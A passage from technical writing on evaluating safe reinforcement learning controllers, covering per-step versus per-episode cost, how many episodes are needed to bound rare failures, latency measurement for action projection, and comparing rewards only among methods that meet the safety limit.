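Episode length matters for a similar reason. In its tests with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other methods. Zhao and colleagues explain that the robot took longer, more cautious routes around the hazards and so spent more steps in each episode.

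The test also needs enough episodes to reveal rare failures. An engineer needs about 300 independent episodes without a violation to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes are unsafe.

The delay should be measured on the computer that will control the machine, from the sensor reading to the final command. For action projection, it should include the time taken by the constraint model, the solver and any simulation of a backup controller. A policy with parameter projection needs only the pass through its network.

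Rewards are comparable only among methods that meet the safety limit. For an expected-cost constraint, the engineer first removes every method whose average cost exceeds the budget. For a state-wise constraint, a single violation within the assumed operating conditions disproves a claim of safety at every step, whatever the average cost. The run with the violation is worth examining before any further training, because the engineer can use its log of states, proposed actions and corrected actions to find out whether the constraint model, the solver or the definition of the safe set was at fault.
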